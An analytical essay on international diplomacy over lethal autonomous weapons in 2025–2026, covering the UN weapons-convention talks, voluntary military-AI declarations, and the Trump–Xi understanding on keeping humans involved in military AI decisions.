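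The parties review the convention every five years. At the 2021 review, 40 countries wanted new law on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), but the conference could not agree to negotiate it. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. In 2023 the parties gave the experts the more modest task of agreeing on the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

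The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described it to diplomats the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report sets out what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that the law of war applies to it. It calls for human judgment and control, and lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

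An earlier draft was stronger. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that a person review targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people, but Austria's delegate complained openly that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

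The deleted rule on reviewing targets probably mattered most for delegation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, described the weapons in question as ones that can "identify, select, and engage a target" by themselves. A system that only recommends targets does not fit that description, even if the officer who approves them barely checks them. The deleted rule would have covered such a system, though an army could have complied with a twenty-second review.

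The final text still restricts weapons that cannot be used within the law of war, but using them was already illegal. Italy's delegate said that people can exercise control "directly or indirectly," and indirect control might mean only that an engineer set limits months before an attack. Russia's delegate said each state should choose its own form of control. A government could therefore accept the whole text and probably keep delegating decisions to AI much as before.

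### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions." Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations and wanted a treaty within a year.

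Instead, AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A News adds that the experts will work through 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Because the process requires consensus, any party that objects to a binding treaty can block it again in two years.

This is more than the parties achieved at the 2021 conference, when they gave the experts ten days to "consider proposals." Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open." But a defence ministry choosing its next air-defence system now cannot expect a binding rule before 2028, and countries would then need time to ratify it.

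Russia led the resistance. In September, its delegate said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions because existing law already covers these weapons, which he said have "big advantages." At the start of the November conference, Russia delayed the discussions by demanding limits on participation by the European Union and non-governmental organisations, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia stalled deliberately.

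The same diplomats said that American delegates tried to find a compromise. But according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, the United States did not want a binding treaty either. In September it had asked for several more years of expert work on questions such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected an American proposal to take five years and said governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding text.

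China and Ukraine were among the countries that supported a new protocol or said they were willing to. Ukraine's position is surprising because few armies have stronger reasons to want autonomous drones. One possible explanation is that the drones Ukraine uses most might remain legal, because a pilot chooses the target before target lock takes over. Another is that Ukraine expected Russia to block the protocol and could therefore support it without giving anything up.

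China could also expect others to block a treaty, and its support may be narrower than it sounds. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it as favouring a ban only on the *use* of autonomous weapons. A country could still develop and stockpile the weapons under such a ban. Its rivals would have little reason to feel safer, since that country could start using them on the first day of a war.

### Why one country can stop the rest

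As an invented example, suppose ten countries consider a binding ban on delegating a certain decision to AI. Without the ban, all ten delegate. Nine get a payoff of −4 each, and the tenth, which has much better software, gets 1. With the ban, every country gets 0.

The ban would raise the total from −35 to 0, and nine of the ten countries would vote for it. But the tenth would lose 1, so under a consensus rule it would block the ban. The country with the most to lose from restraint therefore decides for everyone, even if its loss is tiny compared with the others' gains.

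The nine could, in principle, pay the tenth to agree. If each gave it 0.2, it would receive 1.8, more than it loses. But in weapons talks, the easiest thing to offer is an exemption. The tenth country might sign a treaty that leaves out its best weapons, but those are the weapons its neighbours most want to limit.

This also suggests that not every government faces a prisoner's dilemma, since a country facing one would not block a treaty it trusted others to keep. A country that blocks a treaty either expects to do better without limits or doubts that its rivals would comply. Russia's talk of "big advantages" points to the first reason, but its diplomats may not have given their real motives.

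Consensus has sometimes produced real limits. Under the CCW, states agreed to a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, which has held well, and a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. Neither required the major powers to give up much that they wanted in a war. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* overlooks the 2003 protocol when it repeats The Guardian's claim that the CCW has adopted no new law in 30 years.

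Many governments also value the CCW because the major powers are in it. India's delegate gave this as a reason to keep the talks there. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate, but it too warned against moving the talks elsewhere, since competing forums could deepen divisions between countries.

### A treaty without the major powers

Enough countries support a treaty to try negotiating one. More than 95 spoke in favour at the November conference, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and The Guardian counted more than 100. That is over twice as many as in 2021, but the added support did not produce a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

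In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, support looks broader still. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In 2025, 156 states backed the committee's resolution on the subject. The General Assembly's final resolution that year asked CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations." The International Committee of the Red Cross describes the 2026 text as a call to negotiate one.

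These resolutions are not binding, and a vote for one is weak evidence that a government would accept a treaty. At least 60 more states voted for the October resolution than spoke in favour of a treaty in Geneva, although some of them are not parties to the CCW. Opposition has grown. According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the Assembly's resolution in December 2024. The United States joined the opponents in 2025.

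The Assembly could start treaty negotiations itself, and Stop Killer Robots had named it as an alternative if the CCW failed. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days later. Some governments went outside the UN to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons (Le Poidevin).

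Countries that agree with each other can write stricter rules, and write them faster. Their treaty may also influence countries outside it by making a weapon disreputable. The United States never joined the ban on cluster munitions, but the last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, partly because of weak demand and political pressure. However, the United States still had large stocks and sent some to Ukraine in 2023.

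A treaty does least to change a country's incentives when its main enemy stays out. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two air defences, a country whose neighbour delegates gets −5 if it retains the decision and −4 if it delegates too. If it signs a treaty that the neighbour has refused, delegating is still the better choice unless breaking the treaty would lower its payoff by more than 1, through lost reputation or aid. Countries may also leave such a treaty. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have recently withdrawn from the ban on landmines, which Russia never joined, because of the Russian threat.

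Two neighbours that mainly fear each other are in a better position. If both join a breakaway treaty, each gains some assurance about the other, and neither needs Russian or American consent. Such a treaty might therefore work well in much of Latin America, where support is strong. It would help less along Russia's borders or in the Taiwan Strait, where the pressure to delegate decisions to AI is much greater.

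### Declarations that anyone can sign

Voluntary declarations avoid the veto problem because a government that dislikes one can stay out. Most of those on military AI come from a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It calls on countries to test their systems, review whether new weapons are legal, have senior officials oversee risky uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

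| Text | Countries that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023** | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| **Political Declaration, 2023** | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| **REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024** | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| **REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026** | 35 | No | No |

The figure for the Political Declaration comes from the US State Department's list. Hiebert gives the figures for the last two summits and says 85 countries attended the most recent one, in Spain in February 2026. Russia and Israel did not sign the text from that summit either.

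The Political Declaration became less specific before most countries joined. Its first version, from February 2023, said that people should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version, published that November, left this out. China and Russia never joined, so the declaration gave the United States no new information about the two rivals that mattered most to its decisions.

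The 2026 text called for human oversight, careful testing and transparency about how AI is used in conflict, according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*. It had no penalties or inspectors, so a government could have signed it and changed nothing, which makes the refusals harder to explain. Perhaps officials thought even a voluntary promise would have some effect, since allies, courts and their own lawyers could hold them to it. They may also have objected more to the forum than to the text.

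At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma," in which a country might be willing to accept limits but fear that a rival would ignore them and field better weapons.

If the problem is strictly a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary declaration cannot solve it, because each country would do best to sign and then delegate decisions to AI anyway. A declaration might help a little in an assurance game, where each country would prefer to hold back as long as the others did, though a government that plans to cheat can sign as easily as an honest one.

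The fall from more than 60 signatures to 35 could do some harm in an assurance game. A defence ministry that was unsure whether others would hold back has seen the two strongest military powers decline even to say that they would, and it may now think restraint by others is less likely. However, refusing to sign does not commit either country to delegating more.

### Two promises between Washington and Beijing

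Meeting in Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping also affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Both governments published the commitment, which makes it awkward for either to deny.

Like earlier promises of this kind, the Lima statement required little of the United States and China, because their incentives already favoured human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It may still have been reassuring, because China had said much less about AI and nuclear weapons in public than the United States had.

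A broader understanding followed two years later, when Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while diplomats in Geneva were still arguing about autonomous weapons. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [AI] makes." He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

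Chinese accounts are more general. Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control," according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff (2026). This was a proposal by Xi about AI as a whole, and it did not single out military decisions. The official Chinese summary also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The United States had not yet published its summary when that story appeared.

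American delegates in Geneva gave a third version that week. According to The Guardian, they said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but they did not treat this as a reason to support a treaty. If the leaders had agreed on the principle, a binding text that said the same would have placed few new limits on the United States. The delegates' reluctance suggests that Washington wanted to remain free to interpret the principle for itself.

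Bessent first spoke of "any" military decision and then only of "major" actions, and it is not always clear which actions are major. Invading an island clearly is, but sinking one patrol boat or shutting down a port's computers may not be. The imagined clash between two warships would probably have counted as minor until the missiles hit.

"Involved" is just as vague. A person is involved if an officer studies each target, but also if a general orders an offensive in which 10,000 drones choose their own targets. Bessent later said that neither side should *launch* a major operation without a human involved. Under that wording, one human decision at the start would be enough, even if every weapon used afterwards were fully autonomous.

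Neither government has announced a way to check whether the other complies. A Chinese commander who wants to know whether American officers approve each strike has no new evidence since the summit except Bessent's word.

On these terms, the Shenzhen understanding mostly covers decisions that leaders would want to make themselves anyway, such as whether to start a war. States are most tempted to delegate decisions in air defence, electronic warfare and target selection, where each action looks small. The understanding seems not to cover these decisions, although one of them could start the crisis that leads to a major operation.

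Even a vague promise can be a start, because it lets officials on both sides discuss definitions. The two governments have already agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. If they used these to agree, for example, that an officer must approve any shot at a ship or aircraft with people on board, the understanding would begin to affect decisions that their armed forces are tempted to delegate to AI.

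### "Nothing to do with competition"

Three days before the summit, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent remotely from data centres in other countries. According to Mint, officials at Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

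Bessent said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition." He was right in the sense that the agreement does not limit how many chips either country can buy or how powerful its models can become. A country can require an officer to approve every strike and still compete to build the best AI.

Rivals have kept such limits before. The Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted through years of nuclear build-up because it protected each navy from accidents that neither wanted. An understanding on human involvement could survive a dispute over chips for the same reason.

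Countries can compete by delegating decisions to AI, so an agreement that limited delegation would take away a possible advantage. Bessent's claim that the Shenzhen understanding has nothing to do with competition is therefore most plausible if the understanding is weak and neither side gave up anything it wanted.

The chip limits may also affect how much China wants to delegate, but the direction is unclear. With fewer chips, it may have less capable AI to delegate to. But Chinese leaders who expect to fall behind might be more willing to take risks with the software they have, as the weaker side sometimes does in models of technology races. Cheap drones need few advanced chips, so the restrictions would do little to stop China from automating them.

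They could do more damage to trust. Chinese officials have seen the United States try to keep them behind in AI and, in the same week, promise restraint in using it. The officials could reasonably suspect that Washington wants to preserve its lead and would delegate more decisions to AI if that became useful. Bessent gave them some grounds for that suspicion when he said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

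Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, and their trade truce needs renewing by 10 January. Frequent meetings can make promises more reliable, because a leader who breaks one soon has to face the other. They also make it easy to trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. A promise that requires no sacrifice and that nobody can check would be among the first things either side could give up in a dispute over chips.
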